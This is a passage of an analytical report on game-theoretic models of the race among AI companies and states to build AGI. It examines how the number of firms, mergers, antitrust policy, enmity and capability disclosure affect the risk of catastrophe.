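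Polborn's model divides only the prize, V, by the number of firms, n. A firm that would have lost the race anyway has no prize to forfeit, but it still suffers the harm from a catastrophe, D. As Polborn puts it, "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die". A firm's expected loss from a catastrophe is therefore V/n + D, which falls only from 3.5 to 3.1 as the number of firms grows. The gain from haste shrinks much faster, so firms become more careful.

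The disagreement therefore depends on D. If firms feared nothing from doom except losing the prize, both conditions would reduce to (n−1)/n, and adding firms would increase haste in both models.

Reality may lie between the baseline and Polborn's model. Suppose a firm's carelessness adds a fraction φ as much danger when it loses as when it wins. The baseline has φ = 0, and Polborn's model has φ = 1. The doom loss then counts 1 + φ(n−1) times instead of once. With V = 1 and D = 3, a third firm makes the others more careful only if carelessness adds more than two-thirds as much danger when a firm loses as when it wins (φ > 2/3).

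### Which assumption fits AI companies

Several AI companies sell powerful systems at the same time, and the others stay in business when one takes the lead. Polborn's assumption looks better on that evidence. Armstrong and his co-authors count only the winner's safety, which makes sense if the first AGI ends the race, perhaps because its owner can prevent anyone else from building one. Counting only the winner's safety is also a reasonable approximation if only the most advanced system is dangerous, as Fudenberg and Koh roughly assume.

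Polborn's model also assumes, less realistically, that all the firms face the same critical level, so if the most reckless system turns out to be harmless, the rest are too. Ten systems are then no more dangerous than the most reckless one alone. This could be roughly right if the danger lies in something the systems share, such as a training method that fails beyond some level of capability. It would be wrong for failures specific to one company, such as a bug in its monitoring or the theft of its model, because each additional system then adds another chance for something to go wrong.

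The next table shows the running example under three assumptions, with V = 1, D = 3, α = 1 and a survival probability of 0.9(1 − x) for each firm. The last column assumes that each firm's system has an independent chance of causing doom.

| Firms | Only the winner can cause doom | Any firm can, at one shared critical level | Every firm can, independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.0% | 16.0% | 29.4% |
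| 3 | 22.9% | 15.6% | 39.9% |
| 5 | 25.0% | 14.3% | 53.7% |
| 10 | 26.5% | 12.5% | 73.8% |

Firms make the same choices in the last two columns. Their speed share falls from 6.7 percent with two firms to 2.8 percent with ten, because in both cases carelessness does harm whoever wins. But when the dangers are independent, the extra care doesn't offset the risk from the extra systems, so the total risk rises. Part of the rise comes from the 10 percent risk that safety work can't remove, which each new system adds again. Without that part, the total would still rise from 12.9 percent with two firms to 24.9 percent with ten. Gan, whose model also lets the catastrophe start at any lab, gets a similar pattern when each lab carries a fixed hazard.

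Polborn and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues could both be right, because each firm can become more careful as rivals multiply while the overall danger still rises. Someone who looked only at safety budgets would then wrongly conclude that the danger was falling.

### Mergers and antitrust

A single patient firm is the safest case under all three assumptions, because it has no rival to beat. Few mergers produce a monopoly, however, and whether the others raise or lower the risk depends on the assumption.

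Suppose two of three equal firms merge, so that the merged firm has twice its rival's resources. If only the winner can cause doom, the merged firm chooses a speed share of 9.6 percent, against the rival's 12.2 percent, and the doom risk drops from 22.9 to 19.5 percent. This risk is slightly lower than with two equal firms, because the larger firm is both more careful and more likely to win. A merger in a crowded industry lowers the risk much less. Going from ten equal firms to nine lowers it by about a sixth of a percentage point.

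Under Polborn's assumption, going from three equal firms to two raises the risk only from 15.6 to 16 percent, which is a weak argument for blocking a merger. It matters more which firms are merging. If the deal puts the most reckless developer under more cautious owners, everyone else can be more careful too, but if it gives that developer more resources without changing its aims, nothing improves. If each firm's system is an independent source of danger, going from three firms to two cuts the risk by about ten percentage points, provided that the merged company stops developing one of its systems, because two teams building separate models under one owner are still two sources of danger.

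Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude only that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments. Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have room to pursue both safety and new capability. Her proposal runs against a long-standing presumption in competition policy. In September 2026 Europe's top antitrust enforcer said that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Polborn's model can support that view, but only where firms share one critical level and value winning less than they fear doom.

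These calculations leave out the harms that antitrust law mainly exists to prevent. A monopolist can charge customers more and offer them less, but the models have no customers. The probability of doom also doesn't measure the great power a company would hold if it alone controlled AGI. Cutting the risk of extinction by three percentage points might justify a lot of overcharging, but a regulator would need to believe that estimate, and whether having fewer firms raises or lowers the risk depends on an assumption that nobody has tested.

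Regulators in America and Europe are investigating a different issue, the monopolisation of key parts of the AI supply chain (Bologa, *AI Antitrust*, 2026). The US Justice Department, for example, is examining whether Nvidia, the chip maker, would gain control over an important distribution point by buying Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, for $12.9 billion (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026). The purchase would not remove a developer from the race to AGI, so the race models give no reason to expect it to affect the speed shares through the number of rivals.

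Firms that don't merge can still reduce the pressure to hurry by agreeing on safety measures or pace. OpenAI disclosed in September that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and Amodei asked the US government to mediate such cooperation or at least enable it, as Yildirim reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (2026). AI companies then sought a broad exemption from antitrust liability for a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

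The suspicion is reasonable, since an agreement to slow down could also protect the companies involved from newcomers. Gan would separate agreements on research pace and safety standards from agreements on prices or output, but he concedes that his model does not prove an exemption harmless. He points to existing Justice Department guidance, under which the benefits of qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting are weighed case by case against harm to competition. An agreement on pace or safety does not change the number of firms, so a regulator could allow it without first deciding whether two rivals are safer than three.

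## Why firms race when winning is worth less than nothing

In the baseline race, adding firms raises the risk of doom and so lowers the value of winning. A firm that knows it will arrive first, but not whether its system is safe, has an expected payoff of qV − (1−q)D. With V = 1 and D = 3, this payoff is 0.2 with two firms, 0 with five and −0.02 with six. All six firms keep racing even though a firm certain to win would prefer that nobody built AGI.

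This happens above a certain number of firms, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the critical market size. In their own model, the effect of extra resources on the doom risk also changes sign at that number.

### The critical market size

In the baseline model, the winner breaks even when the conditional doom risk equals V/(V+D), which is 25 percent in the example. Five firms produce exactly that risk. The cutoff depends heavily on how bad firms think doom is. If D is 2, the winner breaks even at 33.3 percent, but the risk never exceeds 32.5 percent however many firms compete, so winning always has a positive value. If D is 4, three firms make the value negative, and if D is 5, two do. Nobody knows the ratio of D to V that precisely for a real company, so we can't use the model to determine which side of the cutoff today's industry is on.

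The average firm expects to lose from the race well before the winner does. With two firms, the winner's expected payoff is 0.2, but each firm's payoff from the race as a whole, calculated earlier, is −0.20.

If the sixth firm stays in the race, its chance of a safe victory is worth 0.124 and its expected loss from doom is 0.766, for a payoff of −0.64. If it leaves, the other five slow down slightly and the risk of doom falls from 25.5 to 25 percent, but the firm has no chance of a prize and its expected payoff is −0.75. So it stays, and is better off by 0.11. Its presence lowers the other five firms' payoffs by 0.04 each, or 0.21 in total, which is nearly twice what it gains.

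Firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy. This reasoning could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about catastrophe while spending billions on the technology that might cause it.

The sixth firm's decision depends on the assumptions that racing costs nothing and that leaving offers no protection. If staying in the race cost more than about 11 percent of the prize, the firm would leave. If leaving spared it even a sixth of the doom loss, its expected payoff from leaving would be −0.625, slightly better than staying. Leaving could well offer that much protection from a disaster that ended in lawsuits against the remaining firms, but it would offer none from human extinction.

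### What a firm gains by beating a rival

When rivals will build AGI anyway, a firm has to compare its own victory with a rival's, rather than with a world without AGI. Let q₁ be the probability of survival if the firm wins and q₂ the probability if its rival does. The firm's own victory is worth q₁V − (1−q₁)D, and the rival's is worth −(1−q₂)D to it. Subtracting the second from the first gives the gain from displacing the rival:

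q₁V + (q₁ − q₂)D.

If the two are equally safe, the doom term disappears and the gain is q₁V. This is positive no matter how bad doom is, so six equally safe firms can all race for something with a negative value.

The doom term matters again when one firm is safer than the other. Suppose a firm has q₁ = 0.75 and its rival has q₂ = 0.85. With D = 3, the firm gains 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45 by winning, so it still wants to win. With D = 10, the gain is 0.75 − 1.00 = −0.25, and the firm would do better to let the safer rival win. The gain is zero at D = 7.5. A hostile firm may still want to win at D = 10. If it values a safe victory for its rival at −1 instead of 0, its gain from winning rises to 0.60.

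A firm seldom thinks its rival is safer. If it believes it is the safer one, with a figure of 0.85 against the rival's 0.75, it gains 1.15 by winning when D = 3 and 1.85 when D = 10. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, calls the extra term the "saviour premium". Tan sees it in how Amodei, Altman and Musk have each justified competing at the frontier. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, but at least one must be wrong.

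Tan concludes that the actors most worried about doom, and about their rivals' safeguards, have the greatest incentive to race. The baseline model supports only part of this. Distrust adds more to the doom risk when firms fear doom more, but the more fearful firms still put less into speed. Suppose each of two firms thinks that its rival's chance of survival, with the same split of resources, would be ten percentage points lower than its own. With D = 3, this distrust raises their speed shares from 11.1 to 14.8 percent and the doom risk from 20 to 23.3 percent. With D = 10, it raises the speed shares from 4.3 to 9.2 percent and the risk from 13.9 to 18.3 percent. However large D becomes, firms that distrust each other this much never put less than about 5.6 percent into speed, whereas firms that think themselves equally safe would approach zero.

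### A race that no disaster is bad enough to stop

Economists use real-options models to study investments that are costly to reverse. A company that can wait for better information normally does so, and the worse a mistake would be, the longer it waits. Tan asks why this caution should fail in a race to AGI. In his model, two players, which he thinks of as states such as the United States and China, each hold an option to deploy AGI at a cost I. The probability that it is safe grows with the time t spent on safety research:

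q = 1 − e^(−λt).

With a learning rate λ of 0.5 a year, AGI would have a 39 percent chance of being safe after one year, 63 percent after two and 78 percent after three.

Whoever deploys first ends the game. If the winner takes everything, the leader's payoff is qV − (1−q)D − I and the follower's is −(1−q)D. Both include the same expected loss from ruin, (1−q)D, which cancels when the payoffs are set equal. A player is therefore indifferent between leading and following when V = I/q, and will deploy any AGI worth more than this, whatever the size of D.

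Deployment doesn't pay for itself until V reaches [I + (1−q)D]/q, which does rise with D. With q = 0.8, I = 0.1 and D = 3, players rush to deploy once AGI is worth 0.125, although it breaks even only at 0.875. If it is worth 0.5, the leader expects −0.3, but following would mean −0.6. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Raising D to 10 moves its upper end to 2.625 and leaves its lower end where it was, so a worse catastrophe only widens the range of cases in which players deploy at a loss. (The proof in the May 2026 draft misstates the condition for the region to exist and gets a sign wrong, but the result survives. When the follower gets nothing, the region exists for any D above zero, as long as safety is imperfect.)

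The value of AGI moves randomly, as in other real-options models, but Tan derives both thresholds by comparing payoffs at a single moment, without calculating the value of waiting. If one player holds back, its rival is assumed to deploy an equally dangerous system at once. This assumption removes D, the damage from a catastrophe, from the threshold for deploying. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that holds fire keeps the peace. The threshold for a first strike is then [I + (1−q)D]/q, the same formula as the break-even point for AGI, except that q is now the chance that the strike succeeds. If holding back could keep AGI from being deployed, the size of the catastrophe would deter its builders just as it deters nuclear powers.

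The loss from doom also matters to any player that can obtain a binding delay. Take the same figures with V = 1 and D = 3, two years into the safety research. Deploying now yields −0.57. If both players were forced to wait another year, after which each was equally likely to be first, each would expect −0.33. The forced delay is better whenever D exceeds about 1.3, and its advantage grows with D. Without enforcement, the delay would unravel, because each player would want to deploy a day before the other, and then a day before that. Tan accepts that this pressure would disappear for a while if a player had reliable proof that its rival was still far from deployment.

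The other assumption behind the cancellation is that ruin affects everyone equally. In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm that deploys an unsafe AI pays for part of the harm. Both firms may still deploy early when the immediate expected payoff is negative, because an early launch wins market share. But as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, premature deployment gives way to the pattern described earlier, in which one firm waits for its rival's results, and finally to no early deployment. Greater danger therefore does slow the race when firms can survive an accident and have to pay for it.

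### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game

The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues for its title with a very simple game in which each side either builds AGI or refrains. If neither builds, nothing happens. If both build, they are equally likely to win, and only the winner's system can cause doom. The table applies this game to the running example, with V = 1, D = 3 and a safe defeat worth 0.

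| Payoff to the lab | 20% doom risk: rival refrains | 20% doom risk: rival builds | 30% doom risk: rival refrains | 30% doom risk: rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab refrains | 0 | −0.60 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Lab builds | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.55 |

At a risk of 20 percent, each lab does better by building whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that neither built. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At 30 percent, a lab does best to copy its rival. There are then two Nash equilibria, one where both labs build and one where neither does, and the labs must find a way to settle on the second, which is better for both. This is a coordination game, specifically a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only if neither leaves to chase a rabbit.

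The change comes at a doom risk of V/(V+D), or 25 percent, which also sets the critical market size. Above that risk, winning alone is worth less than nothing, so no lab wants to be the only one building. The essay quotes Hunter Ash, a defender of racing, who says deterrence could work only if the risk were well above 50 percent. That would be true if doom were only as bad as victory is good. If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, a risk of 10 percent is enough, and at 99 times, 1 percent is enough. One reader of the essay replied that V could be very large for the people who decide, since AGI might let them live far longer, and anyone who thinks so will put the threshold much higher.

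The essay is right that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad defeat is, because a lab whose rival refrains can't be defeated. But fear of defeat makes it riskier to rely on the rival. At a 30 percent risk of doom, a lab that values defeat at 0 should refrain only if it thinks its rival is at least 64 percent likely to refrain too. If it values defeat at −1, that figure rises to 78 percent. So a pause that both labs want can still fail because neither trusts the other enough, and the essay describes verification and assurance as the hard part.

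The suicide region has the same structure. Leading there is better than following but worse than no deployment, so if both players could refrain, neither would want to deploy alone. Tan gets a different outcome because he treats the rival's acceleration as given. Waiting also makes AGI safer in his model. With the figures used above, deploying alone becomes profitable after just under three years, so players who expect a pause to collapse at that point have reason to break it earlier.

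Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assume that the danger never falls as the technology advances and that a firm that stops cannot restart. While the risk is low compared with the extra profit, a firm continues whatever its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. The danger to both firms depends on the most advanced system, so stopping alone would give up profit without removing the danger. A joint stop therefore becomes more attractive over time in this model, whereas in the suicide region a pause eventually becomes harder to keep.

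Their paper opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer it, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. These answers don't show which game the companies are in. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers a joint pause to a joint race, and the two games differ only in whether the lab would keep racing while the others paused.

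### When careful developers also reach AGI

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the think tank RAND, model a less extreme choice than refraining altogether. Two countries each choose a careful or an accelerated path, both of which lead to AGI. The first to reach it receives A and the second receives B. A careful country facing an accelerated one still has a chance x of being first, and if either accelerates, the added danger lowers both countries' payoffs by c. Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B). The race is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds c and a coordination game if it is smaller.

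With illustrative values of A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the gain from accelerating alone is 24. The table shows one cost below 24 and one above it.

| Payoff to the country | Cost 10: rival careful | Cost 10: rival accelerates | Cost 40: rival careful | Cost 40: rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 26 | 60 | −4 |
| Accelerated | 74 | 50 | 44 | 20 |

Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose a path and keep to it until AGI arrives, while benefiting from ordinary AI progress. Careful development can then be stable even when the cost is only 10, provided that its payoff before AGI arrives is sufficiently higher than the payoff from accelerating alone. Restraint is easiest to sustain while AGI still seems far away, because the required difference grows with the chance that AGI arrives in each round. The difference must be about 1.6 per round if that chance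 is 10 percent, and 14 if it is 50 percent.

Two other studies of rivalry between states find that shared danger can make cooperation possible. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes matters worse, whereas adding cumulative existential risk could create conditions for cooperation. Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe the race to superintelligence as a "trust dilemma". They argue that the assumptions usually used to justify racing, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, also imply that the race is extremely dangerous.

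### Whether a rival is certain to race

*Against racing to AGI* starts from the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind: 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do, and 0 for holding back while the other races. It then lowers the payoff from a joint race to 1, because racing raises several risks, including war and misuse, that would remain even if developers learned to control AGI. It also lowers the payoff from racing alone to 3, because a decisive advantage may require a very long lead, which a rival could shorten by stealing the leader's model or sabotaging its data centres.

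After these changes, the paper no longer describes racing as the dominant strategy, but racing is still weakly dominant. If its rival holds back, an actor gets 3 either way. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. An actor with any doubt about its rival would therefore still race. To reverse this, racing against a rival that holds back would have to be worth less than 3. The paper mentions that it might be, because extinction could be far worse than a rival's victory, but doesn't include this in its payoffs.

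Its better argument is that an actor's choice influences its rival's. Suppose the rival has a 40 percent chance of racing if the actor holds back and an 80 percent chance if the actor races. The paper's final payoffs are intended only as a ranking, but if they are taken literally, holding back has an expected payoff of 1.8 and racing 1.4. With the original payoffs, racing would still be better, at 2.4 compared with 1.8. The case for holding back therefore requires both a dangerous race and a rival that responds to restraint.

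*Against racing to AGI* takes no position on what an actor should do if its rival is certain to race, and calls that case unrealistic. The suicide region depends on that case. The two papers therefore disagree less about the logic of the race than about whether one side's restraint could still change the other's plans. In 2025, *Against racing to AGI* held that no real AGI race had begun, since governments were investing relatively little and anyone could download many of the leading models.

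### A second dangerous system

All the games in which firms race despite a negative payoff share the assumption that once a rival is building AGI, another builder adds little or no danger. Abraham and colleagues say future work could change this assumption, and doing so greatly alters the build-or-refrain game. If each lab's system has its own independent 20 percent chance of causing doom, a lab whose rival builds gets −0.76 by building too and −0.60 by refraining, so it refrains. It would still build if its rival refrained. Each lab therefore wants to be the only builder, and the race becomes a game of chicken. If each system's risk is 30 percent, refraining is better whatever the rival does, and neither lab builds.

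A company that says it must race because others will is therefore also assuming that its own system would mostly replace the danger from its rivals' systems rather than add to it. This is plausible mainly if the first AGI ends the race.

### Smaller disasters

Tan expects "warning shots", or disasters short of catastrophe, to change little, although some people hope they would frighten everyone into slowing down. His examples include a trading system that sets off a financial collapse and a program that cuts power to hospitals to balance the electricity grid. Such events would raise players' estimates of D, which has no effect on when they deploy, except that players who think themselves safer than their rivals would speed up. Tan expects a larger effect only if the events are severe enough to bring in measures such as liability or prize-sharing.

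This follows if the rival is sure to deploy, but a warning shot could also turn the prisoner's dilemma in the first table into a coordination game. It would do so if it raised both labs' estimates of the doom risk from 20 to 30 percent. A rise in D from 3 to anything above 4 would have the same effect, even with the risk still at 20 percent. The labs might go on building, each because it expected the other to. But a pause that would previously have needed penalties could now hold without them if each lab trusted the other to keep it.

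The effect also depends on whose system failed. Suppose two labs each put their chance of survival at 0.8, and an accident at one lowers its figure to 0.7. With D = 3, that lab's gain from beating its rival falls from 0.8 to 0.4, while the rival's rises from 0.8 to 1.1. With D = 10, the lab that had the accident would rather lose the race, and its rival would want to win even more.

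## Capability leads, hostility and what firms know about each other

The firms in most of the earlier models start out equally capable and know it. Real AI companies differ in capability, and each has only a rough idea of how advanced its rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies how both facts affect the risk of catastrophe, and finds that the risk usually grows when competitors learn more about one another's capabilities, and even when they learn more about their own.

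### A race decided by skill minus caution

Each of n firms has a capability c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ. Each firm chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and its score is c − s. The firm with the highest score builds AGI first. Its system is safe with probability s and causes doom otherwise, so only the winner's safety level affects the risk of doom, as in the baseline model.

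A firm gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes doom, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a firm doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as doom. These are the baseline's payoffs in different units, with e equal to V/(V+D), so enmity is 0.25 in the running example, where V = 1 and D = 3. An enmity of 1 corresponds to D = 0, where a firm loses only the prize if doom occurs. Enmity falls if firms trust each other more, but also if they fear doom more.

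The value of μ determines how much capability counts compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a firm's score. If μ is 0.5, that is twice as much as the largest possible lead in capability adds, and if μ is 10, dropping precautions seldom changes who wins.

### Three states of knowledge

Suppose nobody knows any firm's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work. All firms then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one firm lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Taking victory from an equally safe rival is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is ε/n, since the firm's own safety matters only if it wins. Setting the two equal gives

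s = μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller.

Now suppose each firm knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. It beats all of them with probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Lowering its safety slightly lets it overtake rivals that are a little more capable, and it overtakes more of them if scores are bunched together. In equilibrium the gain and the cost balance when se(n−1) = x(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is

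s = x/(1 + e(n−1)), or 1 if that is smaller.

More capable firms take more precautions but still have higher scores, so the most capable firm always wins.

If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the two strongest firms matters. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The follower can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which is then roughly its payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It prefers to let the leader win as long as es is no more than Δ, so the most safety the leader can afford is

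s = Δ/e, or 1 if that is smaller.

Take two firms with e = 1 and μ = 1.5. If neither knows any firm's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the risk of doom is 25 percent. If each knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/2. The winner's capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5 and the risk is 50 percent. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead, which averages 0.5, but safety can't rise above 1 even when the lead does, so the risk is slightly higher, at 51.9 percent.

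The risk doubles when firms learn their own capabilities because their scores move closer together. Firms that know nothing about capabilities all choose the same safety level, so their scores are as spread out as their capabilities, over 1.5 units. Firms that know their own capability set their safety level at half of it, so their scores span only 0.75 units. A firm that cuts safety slightly then overtakes twice as many possible rivals. Even a firm with the highest possible capability chooses a safety level of only 0.75, which every firm would have chosen without knowing its capability.

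### When openness is safer than secrecy

Learning a rival's capability as well raises the risk by only two percentage points in this example, and lowers it when firms are less hostile. The table still assumes two firms and μ = 1.5.

| Enmity | Doom risk: nothing known | Doom risk: own capability known | Doom risk: all capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 51.9% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 33.3% | 29.6% |
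| 0.25 | 0% | 23.1% | 15.7% |

When capabilities are public, the leader needs a lead equal to the enmity, e, to be completely safe, so lower enmity reduces the lead it needs. Lower enmity helps less when capabilities are private. A weak firm that took more precautions might lose to an even weaker and more reckless one, so it has a reason to keep its safety low even if it bears its rivals almost no ill will. As enmity approaches zero, the risk falls toward zero when capabilities are public but only toward 14.8 percent when they are private.

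Openness loses this advantage as skill becomes more important. Under secrecy, doom comes from winners with low capability, which requires both firms to be weak. The probability of that falls with the square of μ. With public capabilities, doom comes from close races, and their probability falls only in proportion to μ. Once μ is at least 1 + e, public information is safer for two firms if

μ < [(1 + e)² + e²] / (3e).

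At an enmity of 0.5, the limit is 5/3. At μ = 4, well above that limit, the risk is 4.7 percent under secrecy and 12 percent when capabilities are public.

### More firms, with a temporary reversal

Adding firms makes the race more dangerous if capabilities are public, because the expected gap between the top two, μ/(n+1), shrinks as the number of firms n grows. If capabilities are secret, more firms can instead make the race safer. The next table uses e = 0.5 and μ = 4.

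| Firms | Nothing known | Own capability known | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 0% | 3.1% | 17.2% |
| 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 26.5% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 33.9% | 44.0% |

With private information, only weak firms take risks, and a weak firm is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. That is why Armstrong and colleagues found five firms safer than two when capability matters enough. But each additional firm also makes the others less careful. With two firms, a firm chooses full safety if its capability is above 1.5, but with five it needs a capability of 3. Beyond four firms, this second effect outweighs the first, so the risk is lowest with four, higher with six than with two, and about a third with ten. This is a weak argument for encouraging new entrants, especially as it also requires them to keep their capabilities secret.

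### What the scoring rule takes for granted

If a firm's score is its capability minus its safety, a given level of safety lowers every firm's score by the same amount. A lead of half a unit therefore allows the same level of safety whether the two capabilities are 1 and 0.5 or 10 and 9.5. Suppose instead that a firm's score were its capability multiplied by the share of its resources spent on speed. Against a rival that spends nothing on safety, the leader could then put almost 50 percent of its resources into safety in the first case, but only 5 percent in the second. If speed multiplies capability, as it would for a company with better researchers or more chips, a lead of a given size leaves less room for safety as all firms advance.

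Under the rule, skill also has no effect on safety. A brilliant team and a mediocre one that take the same precautions are equally likely to cause a catastrophe, although in reality the brilliant team might be better at finding faults in its system. Capability is fixed too, so a firm that learns it is behind can take fewer precautions but can't hire people or buy chips to catch up.

The most important assumption is that whoever has the highest score is certain to win, however small the lead. For the journal version, Armstrong and colleagues added the condition "should these results persist in more realistic models" to the abstract.

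### Adding luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that the result about information persists only in part. Their model has two states instead of several firms and keeps the same capabilities, scores and enmity, but the lower score can now win. A competitor's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is its score minus its rival's and m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95 percent. The 2013 model is the limit in which m is infinite.

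The effect of luck is easiest to see when e = 1 and capabilities are public. Each competitor then maximises its safety level times its chance of winning, and its best safety level is 1 divided by (m × its chance of losing), capped at 1. The table compares m = 5 with the 2013 rule.

| Gap in capability | Leader's chance of winning (m = 5) | Doom risk (m = 5) | Doom risk (highest score always wins) |
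|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 47% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 17% | 0% |

Luck makes a close race much safer because cutting corners on safety no longer guarantees victory, though it adds danger when the race is lopsided, since the weaker and more reckless side sometimes wins.

Public information is dangerous because it reveals when a race is close, so luck reduces risk more when capabilities are public than when they are secret. With an enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find public information riskier than private only when m is above about 6. In the 2013 model, the two risks happen to cross almost exactly at these values of enmity and μ, and the formulas put both at 49.5 percent. In this example, public information is therefore the riskier of the two only in races that are decisive but still involve some luck. Complete ignorance is never worse than private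 information, but a company that tests its models every week can't remain ignorant of its own capability.

Whether AI companies should publish what their systems can do thus depends partly on how predictable progress is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one. That would describe AGI built by enlarging and refining today's models, but not AGI that depended on an idea nobody has had. A race can also become more decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed, and American spending on the bomb then rose sharply.

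Their other historical cases are less convincing. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted of turning out missiles in large numbers, and the US Air Force privately believed that America was far behind. The United States rushed to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented the race. It might have, but the Americans had badly overestimated the Soviet arsenal, whereas competitors in the model are uncertain about a rival but assign the correct probabilities.

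Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's safety affect the risk, and find that this makes competitors less careful. In the no-information version of the 2013 example, giving the loser's safety the same weight as the winner's raises the doom risk from 25 to 62.5 percent. Letting losers cause doom had the opposite effect on caution earlier in this report, and the difference comes from enmity. At e = 1, a firm that loses has nothing left to protect, so it doesn't value the safety it contributes in defeat, and its safety counts for only half as much when it wins. A firm with a large D still has a lot to lose after a rival wins, so it has a reason to stay careful.

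### What a lead buys

In the 2013 model with public capabilities, a leader can turn its whole lead into safety, and only the nearest follower limits how safe it can be. Suppose e = 1 and two firms have capabilities of 1.4 and 0.6. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a doom risk of 20 percent. If a third firm with a capability of 1.3 joins the race, the leader's safety level drops to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 percent, even though the newcomer never wins.

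A follower that could still win by luck may race rather than accept defeat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* models two states that each choose between pausing, which carries no risk, and racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of doom if the racer wins. With V = 1, D = 3 and luck playing only a small part, evenly matched states can settle on either a joint pause or a joint race. If one state has a lead of 0.2, it does best to pause whatever its rival does, and the rival does best to race. The leader still wins 62 percent of the time, and the risk of doom is 5.7 percent, compared with 15 percent in a joint race. The follower pauses too if it fears doom enough, as it does when D rises to 5.

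Catching up can make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the two are moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard waits unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on deploying early while it is behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a tie is the worst case. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether a firm that catches up feels able to compete without gambling. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) found in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* that players who were behind tended to take more risks than players who were ahead.

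A lead also shrinks over time. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower starts six months behind and catches up partly through its own research and partly because the leader's advances spread to it. A delay for safety therefore shortens the lead by more than the length of the delay. The follower also continues development after the leader reaches AGI, and its system could cause a catastrophe too, so the leader's precautions reduce only the risk from its own AGI. Rivals may also not know how large the lead is. The model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that they see a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay.

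### Warnings that reveal progress

In all these models, what firms know is set in advance, but a real company can choose what to reveal. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement helped defenders prepare, and it also showed competitors what Anthropic could build. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models warnings that reach both defenders and competitors.

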